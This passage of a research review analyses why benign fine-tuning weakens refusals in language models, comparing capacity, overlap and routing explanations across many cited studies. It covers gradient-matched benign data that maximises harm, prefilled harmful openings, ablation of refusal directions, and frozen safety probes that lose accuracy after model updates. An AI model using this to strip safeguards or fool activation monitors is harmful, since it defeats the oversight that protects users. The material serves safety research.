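Here Δθ is the change in the weights, and *F* is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the model's answers to safety prompts change as the weights move in each direction. If only *d* directions out of *n* matter much, a random change puts about *d*/*n* of its squared length into them. For example, if a model with 3 billion weights had a million sensitive directions, a random change would put only about 1/3,000 of its squared length into them. Fine-tuning on unrelated data should then be almost harmless.

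Springer and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which refusals weakened within five steps of training on ordinary instructions. They also compared two sets of 100 examples from Alpaca, one chosen at random and the other by gradient matching, which looks for harmless examples that push the weights in much the same way as harmful ones. Llama-3.2-3B originally had an average harmfulness score of 1.11 on a scale from 1 to 5. Updating all its weights on the random set raised the score to 1.76, and doing the same on the matched set raised it to 3.70. A model trained on openly harmful examples scored 4.51.

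This is some of the best evidence for the overlap view. The two sets came from the same source and had the same number of examples, so the amount of new material can't explain the difference. If updates were random with respect to safety, both sets should have done little harm.

Springer and colleagues also cite a study in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while removing a random 3% barely affected it. They count this against the random-direction model, but it fits that model quite well, because it shows that safety depends on a few sensitive weights and random changes mostly miss them. The problem for the random-direction model is that ordinary training so often disturbs these weights.

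### Curvature as an explanation

Training could move the weights along the sensitive directions in two ways. The fine-tuning gradient may point partly along them from the start. The weights then move along them at a steady rate, and the damage grows with the square of training time. Springer and colleagues are more interested in the second case, where the gradient starts out perpendicular to the sensitive directions but turns towards them as the weights change.

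A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is −*x* − 0.1*xy*, where *x* and *y* are two weights that both start at zero, and safety depends only on *y*. At the start, changing *y* does nothing to the loss, so training increases only *x*. Once *x* is above zero, increasing *y* also reduces the loss, so training raises *y* too. Early on, *x* is roughly *t* and *y* is roughly 0.05*t*², where *t* is the training time. If the damage to safety is ½*y*², it is about 0.00125 at *t* = 1 and 0.02 at *t* = 2, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by about 16.

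Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If safety depends on a few sharply curved directions, and the fine-tuning loss bends the training path towards them, then early on the damage grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. They conclude that fine-tuning defences will fail if they only keep the initial gradient away from those directions.

The proof assumes the bending, which Springer and colleagues call curvature coupling. They did not measure it in a language model, because the calculation requires too much compute, and they did not test the fourth-power law. Damage that grows with the fourth power of time also begins very slowly, so a drop in refusals within five steps seems easier to explain if the gradient overlaps with the sensitive directions from the start.

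They did test an overlap score, calculated by putting the weight change from fine-tuning into the damage formula. When they updated all the weights, the score was higher for harmful examples, bad medical advice and risky financial advice than for ordinary data. But it did not clearly separate ordinary data from the matched Alpaca examples, which an account based on overlap most needs to explain. Under LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. The score also depends on the size of the weight change, not just its direction. Doubling the change quadruples the score, so a high score may just mean that training moved the weights further.

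A dataset's effect also varies between models. Updating all the weights on 100 mathematics problems from GSM8K raised the harmfulness score of a small Qwen model from 1.24 to 3.42, but raised Llama-3.2-3B's only from 1.11 to 1.38. If overlap is responsible, it must depend on both the task and the model.

### The search for a separate place for safety

If safety had its own directions in the weights, developers could prevent later training from changing the weights along them. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and found the main directions of the difference. In a second version, they used the weight change from training only on safe responses. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems, harmful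 examples or a mixture, and kept only the part of the new weight change that lay along these main directions.

The alignment directions carried similar shares of the changes from harmful training and from mathematics training. If they were specific to safety, they should have carried more of the harmful training. Changes along these directions affected both useful and harmful behaviour more than changes along random directions did. For example, the researchers trained Qwen-2.5 1.5B on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. When they kept the part of the change that lay in the top half of the alignment directions, the model solved 55% of test problems and had a harmfulness score of 1.80. With the same number of random directions, it solved 52% and scored 1.68.

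Removing the main directions from the weight change did not separate harmfulness from mathematical ability either, since both fell. Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the weight changes directly. They expected harmful training to overlap most with alignment training, because it undoes alignment, but it overlapped more with training on mathematics.

Ponkshe and colleagues found something similar in the activations. Activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not always have more in common with each other than with activations from mathematics prompts. This does not necessarily contradict the work of Arditi and colleagues, who found a refusal direction by simple averaging, because Ponkshe and colleagues compared the directions along which activations vary most. A model could represent harmfulness clearly along a direction that accounts for little of the total variation, and their comparison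 would probably miss it.

*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested four published methods for locating the parts of a model responsible for safety. The methods look for individual weights, neurons, whole layers or parts of a LoRA correction. If a model has a safety region, a method should find roughly the same one whichever harmful prompts it uses. Li and colleagues ran each method with ten sets of prompts, then divided the number of components that appeared in all ten regions by the number that appeared in at least one, so identical regions would score 1.

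Most scores were between 0.28 and 0.72. They fell sharply when the researchers removed components that also mattered for ordinary tasks, from 0.62 to 0.16 for neurons in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The researchers could not reproduce the method that looks for layers. When each set covered only one kind of harm, the methods that pick out individual weights found more similar regions for more similar kinds of harm. The weights that matter for refusing requests about drugs may therefore differ from those that matter for cybercrime, and a new task could damage one set without damaging the other.

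A low score does not rule out a stable core, because the score counts a component as shared only if it appears in all ten regions. Suppose each region has 100 components, of which 70 appear in all ten regions and 30 appear only in that region. The score is 70 / (70 + 300), or 0.19, even though most of each region is the same. Li and colleagues present their result as a finding about current methods and leave open whether a safety region exists.

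Both studies partly support the overlap view, since training on ordinary skills could damage safety if the two share weights. But if safety overlaps with every skill, it is harder to explain why some tasks do so much more damage than others. Predicting this requires a measure of overlap that distinguishes between tasks, and the scores tried so far do so only partly.

### Drift in the refusal directions

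Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, tracked refusal directions during fine-tuning, starting from the cone of directions that Wollschläger and colleagues had described. As harmful compliance rose, activations on harmful prompts lined up less well with the original cone. The cone recomputed from the partly trained model also turned away from its starting position, and a growing share of the push that training gave to the activations lay along refusal directions.

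These changes could result from the model becoming less safe, or be a side effect of whatever made it less safe. Asif and Amiri's training method is more informative because it intervenes on the refusal directions. It penalizes any movement of the activations along the original refusal directions and lets fine-tuning change them freely otherwise. Models trained this way kept most of their refusals, both after fine-tuning on a few harmful examples and after benign fine-tuning on mathematics, medical questions or general instructions. They did slightly worse on the new tasks.

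This is what we would expect if movement along the refusal directions causes the damage. It also suggests that a fixed set of directions can provide useful protection, despite Springer and colleagues' argument about curvature. The penalty applies throughout training, so it also resists drift that begins after the first few steps. Alternatively, the penalty may simply preserve the refusal signal while the model changes in other ways. Penalising movement along random directions by the same amount would help show how much the choice of direction matters.

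### Why related features may stay close together

The overlap view appears to assume, like the capacity view, that features overlap because the model lacks room. If so, new learning should disturb safety features less in a wider model. But a lack of room can't easily explain the similarities that Minegishi and colleagues measured. Insecure-code latents were about four times closer to toxic latents than random directions would be, so something must have brought them together.

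Minegishi and colleagues suggest that features end up close when they often occur in the same text. Features with opposite directions cancel when both are active, so a network performs better if features that often occur together are close. The researchers suggest, as an intuition they did not measure, that people who discuss insecure code on informal forums often use angry or unsafe language.

A network with enough dimensions could make such features perpendicular if it only had to store them. Features with related meanings may still overlap, because it may be useful for the model to represent what they share. For example, the features for insecure code and toxic text might both include a component for disregard of other people's interests. If two directions of length 1 each have a component of 0.457 along that shared direction and are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine similarity is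 0.209, however many dimensions the model has. Extra width would reduce accidental overlap but not the overlap that comes from shared meaning. Llama-3.1 8B is wider than Gemma 2 2B, yet its insecure-code and toxic latents were closer together.

A shared component would also suggest another explanation for emergent misalignment. Training on insecure code might strengthen the shared component directly, because a careless or malicious author is a good explanation of the code. Toxic features would then strengthen without any spillover from the insecure-code feature. Both explanations predict that the features lie close together and strengthen during the same training. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational and that they did not test the effect of moving the features closer together or further apart.

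The two explanations differ in how much each feature should change. If strengthening the insecure-code feature spills over into the toxic feature, the toxic feature should rise by about a fifth as much. If training instead strengthens a component that both features contain equally, the two should rise by about the same amount. Minegishi and colleagues tracked both groups of latents during training but did not use the relative sizes of the increases to distinguish between the explanations.

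## The view that the features survive and the model stops acting on them

According to the third view, a fine-tuned model that explains how to rob a bank still represents the request as harmful, but this no longer leads it to refuse. On this view, which we can call the routing view, safety training teaches a model to route harmful requests to a refusal, and later training disrupts that route. A small change can break the link between recognising harm and refusing, because the link depends on a few directions in the model's activations and the first few words of the answer.

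### From forgetting to the first few tokens

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, then gave each model 330 harmful instructions. After one pass through the Alpaca instruction dataset, the share of answers to which GPT-4 gave its highest harmfulness rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. The researchers suggested that the models might have forgotten their safety training, or that training for helpfulness might work against harmlessness, but they tested neither explanation.

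Another of their experiments favours the second explanation. They wrote ten examples in which the model calls itself an "absolutely obedient agent" and carries out harmless requests. After ten passes through these examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 87.3% of harmful instructions that addressed it by its new name, up from none before training. The examples taught almost nothing but obedience, so it seems unlikely that a new skill crowded safety out. *DataShield* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis, that fine-tuning on ordinary, benign data weakens safety mainly by making models more compliant in general.

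Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, traced the weakness of safety training to the start of the answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, complied with 68.6% of the same instructions, but with only 2.1% when the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model that has only learned to continue text will usually continue an apology with a refusal, so safety training can succeed by changing only the opening.

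To check whether safety training does this, they compared the chat model's predictions with the base model's at each position in a harmful answer. The predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that. The probability of a harmful answer is

*P*(answer) = *P*(first token) × *P*(rest of the answer, given the first token)

Training can bring the probability of a harmful answer close to zero just by making the model unlikely to start one. The model is then still likely to continue a harmful answer once it has begun. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42% of the time.

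*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for this. Once a reply has opened with a refusal, the model already predicts the rest well, so the later tokens contribute little to the gradient. Recognition of harm seems to persist later into a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and reading the activations there. The further the answer had gone, the easier it was to tell harmful answers from harmless ones. A model can therefore clearly represent an answer as harmful while it is still producing that answer.

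Shallow alignment also helps explain why fine-tuning can remove refusals so quickly. When Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, six updates raised its compliance with harmful requests from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its predictions changed most for the first few tokens. They then tried a training method that penalises changes to the first five tokens strongly and changes to later tokens weakly.

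| New task for Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful compliance: ordinary training | Harmful compliance: opening protected | Task score: ordinary training | Task score: opening protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising dialogues | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The model learned to summarise and to write queries almost as well with its opening tokens protected as without that protection. This is some evidence against the capacity view, under which keeping safety should leave less room for the new skill. But each is a single narrow task, and the model may have had capacity to spare.

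Training can make alignment less shallow. Qi, Panda and colleagues also trained the model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. The retrained model produced harmful content only 2.8% of the time when its answer was started with five harmful tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training on safety examples in stages also suppressed unsafe text much further into the answer.

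### Why the step might be thin inside the model

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared the origins of refusal and moral understanding in OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers publish versions from throughout its training. The directions that separate moral from neutral text were almost in their final form by the end of pretraining. Later training rotated them once, by about 40 degrees, and a probe could detect moral content perfectly at every stage. But the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the base model, so later training largely built it from scratch.

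It is also one of the directions along which activations vary least. When Reblitz-Richardson removed it, OLMo-3 stopped refusing altogether, but its moral judgements hardly changed.

Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between matched requests to find out what refusal depends on. Swapping more of the moral directions had a growing effect on the model's moral judgements, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about what a single harm direction produced. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore seems to use little of what the model represents about right and wrong. This causal result rests on 42 pairs of requests. In a smaller comparison, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals drew on broader moral content, so refusal may use more of a model's moral representations in some models than in others.

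Political censorship offers a parallel. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) removed a direction for political sensitivity from four models. Three then gave accurate answers to questions they had previously evaded or slanted, so they already had the knowledge, but the fourth invented historical events.

Frank also shows that with 48 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, a probe can perfectly fit even randomly shuffled labels. Evidence that a feature has survived must therefore come from prompts the probe was not fitted on.

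All this evidence concerns refusal and censorship, which are only part of safety. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cautions that finding localised components for refusal doesn't show that safety as a whole is an added filter.

### A hundred ordinary examples

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct case for the routing view. The researchers made two safer versions each of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one with 256 extra safety examples and one with about 10,000. The safer versions complied with none of the harmful requests in the test set. The researchers then trained every version on either 100 or 5,000 examples from Alpaca, updating all the weights or using LoRA. The table shows rates of compliance with harmful requests.

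| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
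| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

Updating all the weights on 100 examples made every version comply with most harmful requests. Even 10,000 safety examples gave little protection. Results were similar with Dolly, another set of everyday instructions, and with a version of Llama aligned by a different method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

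Other recently acquired abilities declined much less. The researchers trained separate copies of the models on science questions and then on the same 100 Alpaca examples. Accuracy on the science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4% in Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% in Qwen. Scores for recalling news articles fell from 46.2 to 39.8 in Llama and from 39.4 to 37.9 in Qwen.

The contrast is real, but the percentages make it look larger than it is. Refusal is close to an all-or-nothing choice, so a small shift toward complying can flip most answers. General knowledge also declined more than the science scores suggest. On MMLU, a broad four-option multiple-choice exam, the Llama version with 256 safety examples fell from 66.5% to 52.5%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost about a third of its advantage over chance. After 5,000 examples it scored 30.6%. The training was harsh, and Qi, Zeng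 and colleagues had already found that larger learning rates and smaller batches generally do more damage to safety.

Guo, Chen and colleagues also tested whether the damage came from a few examples that conflict with safety. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful examples, and trained Llama on the 100 that matched least. Harmful compliance still reached 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. With a second ranking method, harmful compliance after training on the low-conflict examples was 62% to 71%, and in one case they did more damage than random ones.

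Gradient conflict therefore affects how severe the damage is, but the damage doesn't require an unusually bad set of examples. This weakens the simplest overlap account but doesn't rule out overlap, because even the lowest-ranked examples may push the weights partly in a harmful direction. And if Springer and colleagues are right about curvature, examples that are harmless to safety at first can become harmful as the weights move.

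### What changed inside the model

Guo, Chen and colleagues used a logit lens to check whether the refusal signal was still there. A logit lens passes a middle layer's activation through the model's output layer to show which words it makes more likely. In the fine-tuned Llama, refusal words still gained strength through the later layers, but words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and ended up higher. This supports the idea that the refusal signal survives but is outweighed.

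The researchers then copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing, and they conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change. But copying that activation would restore refusal wherever the damage had occurred, because it includes the effects of all the earlier layers and the output layer uses it directly to choose the first word. Cao and colleagues, who found that harm was still readable in all 138 of their fine-tuned models, saw changes at the template's last token by the middle layers in five of eight models.

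A similar problem affects their measurements of curvature, the sensitivity to weight changes that Springer and colleagues also studied. After fine-tuning, the curvature in one part of the final layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science answers. The researchers interpret this as the route to refusal becoming fragile. However, they calculated curvature from the gradients of fixed refusal texts, which tend to grow when the model assigns those texts lower probability. The rise may therefore be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause.

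Better evidence comes from how easily refusal returned. Ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Ten examples are very unlikely to teach a model to recognise the many kinds of harm in the test, so the model presumably still recognised them and only had to relearn to refuse. The researchers tested the recovered models on general knowledge but not on whether they refused harmless requests, so part of the recovery could come from refusing too much.

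They also made the fine-tuned models start their answers with an apology. This cut harmful compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama version with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. This result is weaker evidence that safety features survived, because the same method worked on base models with no safety training.

### The argument from dose

The speed of the collapse is an argument against the capacity view. Guo, Chen and colleagues trained the models on 100 examples, which amounted to 25 updates. The models could already follow everyday instructions, so they had little to learn that would need new features. So little material seems unlikely to fill a network with billions of weights.

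Training on more data didn't increase harmful compliance either. Averaged over the six models, updating all the weights on 100 examples led to 71% harmful compliance, and updating them on 5,000 led to 66%. If safety faded as new material took up room, the larger dataset should have led to more harmful compliance.

This second part of the argument is less secure. Harmful compliance can't rise much once a model complies with most requests, so the rate could level off while the features continued to weaken. The models trained on 5,000 examples had also lost much of their general ability, which may have made some answers too poor to count as harmful. Under LoRA, the average rate did rise with the number of training examples, from 7.5% to 30%.

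Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, show that damage can build up before it becomes visible. They trained Qwen3-8B with LoRA on 5,000 examples from Dolly and tracked how far its weights moved towards those of a deliberately harmful model. Early in training the weights moved quickly, but the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the weights moved more slowly and the score dropped below 1. A small amount of fine-tuning that leaves refusals intact may therefore still bring a model closer to losing them.

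The argument from dose is a strong one against the idea that crowding causes the sudden collapse. It doesn't rule out a slower loss of capacity over many tasks, because an experiment with one kind of data can't test for that.

### Could a small update displace a weak feature?

Defenders of the other two views can reply that an update can damage a feature if it is large compared with that feature, even if it doesn't fill the model. An update that shortens a feature's vector by 0.1 takes away 5% of its length if the length is 2, but half if it is 0.2. Masip and colleagues point out that later layers can't repair a loss of capacity, so even a brief disturbance could matter if the feature was already weak.

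Asif and Amiri provide some evidence for this. They found that training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only ten harmful examples made its refusal directions drift. However, those examples directly trained the model to comply with harmful requests, so the result may not carry over to benign data.

The reply is most convincing for the refusal direction, which later training builds and which accounts for little of the variation in activations. But if refusal is the weak feature, the reply comes close to the routing view, because a weak refusal feature is one way the link between recognising harm and refusing could be weak. Quick recovery is compatible with both views, since a few examples might restore a weak feature as easily as a few examples displaced it. The remaining disagreement is whether the model also loses its ability to recognise harm.

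### Where the three views disagree

The three views make different predictions about four things researchers can measure. These predictions are based on the simplest version of each view, and a real model could lose refusals in more than one way.

| Question | Capacity view | Overlap view | Routing view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the information about harm survive? | It fades, so even a refit probe does worse, especially on rare kinds of harm | It may move or become noisier, so a frozen probe can fail where a refit probe succeeds | It survives, so a frozen probe still works at the request's last token |
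| Does damage grow with the number of tasks? | Yes, as long as each task adds new features | It depends on which tasks: one closely related task can do more damage than many unrelated ones | Not much: one task that favours compliance can do most of the damage |
| Does keeping safety cost skill? | Yes, once the model has no spare capacity | Only if the new skill needs the directions that safety uses | Very little, because protecting the step to refusal leaves the rest of the model free to learn |
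| Do larger models suffer less? | Yes, because they have more room | Partly: accidental overlap shrinks, but overlap from shared meaning remains | Not because of their size alone, since extra room doesn't strengthen the step to refusal |

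## Can the model still tell harmful requests from harmless ones?

A fine-tuned model that helps with a bank robbery may have become worse at recognising harm, as the capacity view implies, or it may still recognise the harm and help anyway, as the routing view implies. To test this, Cao and colleagues fitted probes on eight chat models, then applied the frozen probes to 138 fine-tuned versions of those models.

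The eight models come from five families and have 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers trained each one with LoRA on five benign datasets, using three random seeds per dataset, which gave 120 versions. They made another 18 by updating all the weights of two models on three of the datasets. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) train a model to follow instructions, while GSM8K and MedQA (medical exam questions) each train it to solve one kind of problem. Every run used 1,600 examples.

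### Which training weakened refusal

Cao and colleagues counted refusal as weakened if the harmful compliance rate rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 versions. Training on instruction data usually had this effect. LoRA training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs, on Dolly in 18 and on Code-Alpaca in 15, leaving out the one model with a different architecture. Training on GSM8K or MedQA mostly changed harmful compliance by only a few points, except in OLMo-2-13B, where it rose by 23 to 35 points after training on GSM8K.

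Harmful compliance differed by up to 26 points between runs that used the same model and dataset but different seeds. In four of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, refusal weakened with some seeds but not with others. A defender of the capacity view could argue that instruction data require more new features than school mathematics because they are more varied, but that would not explain the differences between seeds.

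### One frozen probe at two tokens

Cao and colleagues took activations at the request's last token and at the last token of the chat template, which is a line break in Llama-3.1. The model has processed the whole request at both points, but it computes the first word of its answer only at the template's last token.

They fitted a probe on the original model at each layer and each of these two tokens. A common measure of a probe is its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. AUROC was a poor measure of change here because the probes started at 0.998 or higher. It depends only on the order of the scores, so the harmful and harmless requests can move much closer together before it falls.

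The researchers therefore also measured how far apart the groups were:

*d′* = (mean score on harmful requests − mean score on harmless requests) / spread of scores within the groups

They divided *d′* in the fine-tuned model by *d′* in the original and called the result retention. A retention of 1 means the frozen probe separates the groups as well as it did before fine-tuning. For each model, they reported the median retention over most of the layers in its second half.

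Suppose harmless requests score 0 on average in the original model and harmful ones score 10, with a spread of 1, so *d′* is 10. After fine-tuning, the harmful average falls to 5 and the spread grows to 1.3, so *d′* is about 3.8 and retention is 0.38. If the scores follow bell curves, AUROC is still 0.997, but a cut-off of 5, halfway between the original averages, misses half of the harmful requests.

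In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each guardrail probe's cut-off so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated release. In the worst case, the probe then flagged 15% of harmless prompts, even though no probe's AUROC had changed by more than 0.006.

### Recognition survives at the request

At the request's last token, AUROC was at least 0.9987 in all 138 fine-tuned versions, and retention ranged from 0.97 to 1.13. One version of Ministral-8B complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, yet its retention was 1.03. Where refusal weakened, training moved the activations by a median of about half the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, but the gap along the probe's direction remained intact.

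At the template's last token, median retention was 0.38 in the versions where refusal had weakened and 0.87 in the others. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while harmless requests had stayed where they were. Where refusal had weakened, the original cut-off missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this token, compared with at most 3% at the request's last token. Retention at the template's last token tended to be lower in versions where harmful compliance had risen more, with a rank correlation of −0.87 across all 138 versions. At the request's last token, the correlation was only 0.16.

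To track individual requests, the researchers rescaled the scores so that 0 was the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 was its average for harmful ones. At the template's last token, the bank-robbery request scored 1.02 in the original Llama model. It scored 0.52 in the version trained on Alpaca, which planned the heist, and 1.01 in the version trained on GSM8K, which refused. At the request's last token, the probe still classed it as harmful in both versions.

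Other requests show that the score at the template's last token reflects a tendency to refuse but does not determine the model's response. After training on Alpaca, the score fell from 0.65 to 0.01 on a request for tools that collect email addresses from websites, and the model listed some. It fell from 0.97 to 0.30 on a request for help growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home, but the model still advised against growing them.

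Across the versions where refusal had weakened, the harmful requests that models complied with had a median score of 0.39 at the template's last token, compared with 0.62 for those they refused. At the request's last token, the ones they complied with still scored 0.95. The original models' scores poorly predicted which requests models would later comply with (AUROC 0.45 to 0.68), whereas we might expect models to comply with borderline requests first if training had only added noise to a fading signal.

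The drift also began early. In the LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusal, retention at the template's last token had fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 updates. By then, harmful compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points. We would expect this order if the drift causes the compliance, but both could also have the same cause, which the probe detects sooner.

### Has the signal moved or shrunk?

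Cao and colleagues also fitted new probes on each fine-tuned model to find out how much of the loss was displacement, and they ran several other checks. The table shows median retention.

| Probe and test | Request's last token, refusal weakened | Request's last token, refusal kept | Template's last token, refusal weakened | Template's last token, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe, main test | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
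| Refit probe, main test | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen probe, similar safe and unsafe prompts | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Frozen probe, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Where refusal had weakened, the frozen probe lost 62% of the separation at the template's last token, and the refit probe lost 33%. Roughly half of the apparent loss was therefore displacement. The rest was a real reduction, which could support the capacity view. But in the same layers of the same models, the refit probe lost nothing at the request's last token. A shortage of room would have to affect one token but not another just before it. That is possible, because the model also represents its planned answer at the template's last token, which could add interference. A simpler explanation is that the signal from the request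 to the template is weaker.

The probe for request length, which tested whether a request was longer than the median for its group, shows that some of the change is unrelated to safety. At the template's last token, its retention fell to 0.58 where refusal had weakened and to 0.72 where it had not. Fine-tuning trains a model to begin its answers differently, so much of the information a probe can detect at this token would be expected to change.

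The harmfulness probe followed refusal much more closely than the length probe did. In each of the eight models, the harmfulness probe's retention at the template's last token was lower in every version with weakened refusal than in any version without weakened refusal. The length probe separated the two groups this cleanly in only two models.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, was more pessimistic about frozen probes. Duan tested four kinds of probe on two chat models after various updates. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 36% of tests of the harmfulness probes. That figure includes updates that only stored the weights less precisely, which rarely did much damage. Across all four kinds of probe, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of tests after LoRA updates.

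Differences in method help reconcile the two studies. Duan took activations at the last token of the formatted prompt, which is normally part of the template, where Cao and colleagues also found a large change. Duan's test was also harder, with a typical starting AUROC of 0.946 for harmfulness. If the scores follow bell curves, a probe that starts there and keeps 38% of its separation between harmful and harmless prompts falls to about 0.73, while the same loss barely lowers the AUROC of a probe that starts near 1. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that much of the signal had moved.

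A frozen probe can also keep working after a feature's direction changes substantially, so even perfect performance doesn't show that the direction has stayed the same. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a safety direction rotated by 30 to 35 degrees as models learned to imitate the outputs of other models, but the probe's AUROC changed by only about 0.01.

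*Q-realign* (2026) reports that activations separate harmless from malicious inputs much less well after fine-tuning. Part of its evidence is a count of refusals in answers generated directly from middle layers. This count measures the model's inclination to refuse, which can weaken even when the model still recognizes harmful requests. In *DataShield*, harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separable after benign fine-tuning. On harmful prompts, the model's activations scored higher for both harmfulness and compliance than they had before fine-tuning.

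### Does the probe detect harm or wording?

A probe can separate harmful requests from harmless ones because they are phrased differently. Such a probe would keep working even if the model lost all understanding of harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found strong signs that probes rely on phrasing in this way when trained on the same public collections that Cao and colleagues used.

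In one test, researchers trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations to distinguish harmful requests from Alpaca instructions, with 99.5% accuracy. They then made the harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probe labelled only 20.6% of these rewritten requests as harmless. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, it labelled 96% correctly. Simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases, with no access to a language model, did nearly as well as the probes on the original test.

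*Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an exploratory report by Maruyama and Pace, found that a harmfulness direction had an AUROC of about 0.9 even in a nearly untrained network. On reworded test prompts, AUROC was only 0.6 to 0.8 early in training and gradually improved as training continued. An untrained network doesn't understand harm, so the high early score presumably came from differences in vocabulary between the harmful and harmless prompts.

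Cao and colleagues checked for such shortcuts and found that the results held for pairs of harmful and harmless requests with the same number of words. The results also held at the last token of requests from XSTest, which contains safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as "How to kill a Python process", and truly unsafe counterparts. Retention in this test was 0.96 where refusal had weakened. The probes are therefore unlikely to have detected only length or a few alarming words.

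The results were less reassuring for requests from other sources. Even in the original models, AUROC at the request's last token was only 0.83 to 0.96, so differences between the collections had helped the probes in the main test. After fine-tuning, retention was 0.84 where refusal had weakened and 0.94 where it had not. AUROC fell by at most 0.07, so the models kept most of the distinction, but some loss of recognition may accompany the loss of refusal. The study also pooled different kinds of harm, so it could have missed a larger loss for rare kinds, where the capacity view predicts the most damage.

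### Harmfulness and refusal can come apart

The contrast between the two tokens makes sense if a model represents harmfulness separately from refusal. Zhao and colleagues, who identified the harmfulness direction, found that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Pushing activations along either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so an experimenter can't tell from refusals alone which feature they have changed.

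That is why they also asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly" for harmless requests, and pushing the other way changed it from "Certainly" to "No" for a request about making a bomb. The direction therefore seems to affect how the model judges a request.

The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. When the researchers pushed the model along it, the model usually still answered "No" about a harmless request, which they took to mean that its judgement hadn't changed. But "No" is also a word of refusal, so a push towards refusal might produce it whatever the model judged. In a discussion of their post, Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that the direction may simply make refusal words more likely, which may not be the same as deciding to decline.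 Neutral answer labels such as "A" and "B" would make a better test.

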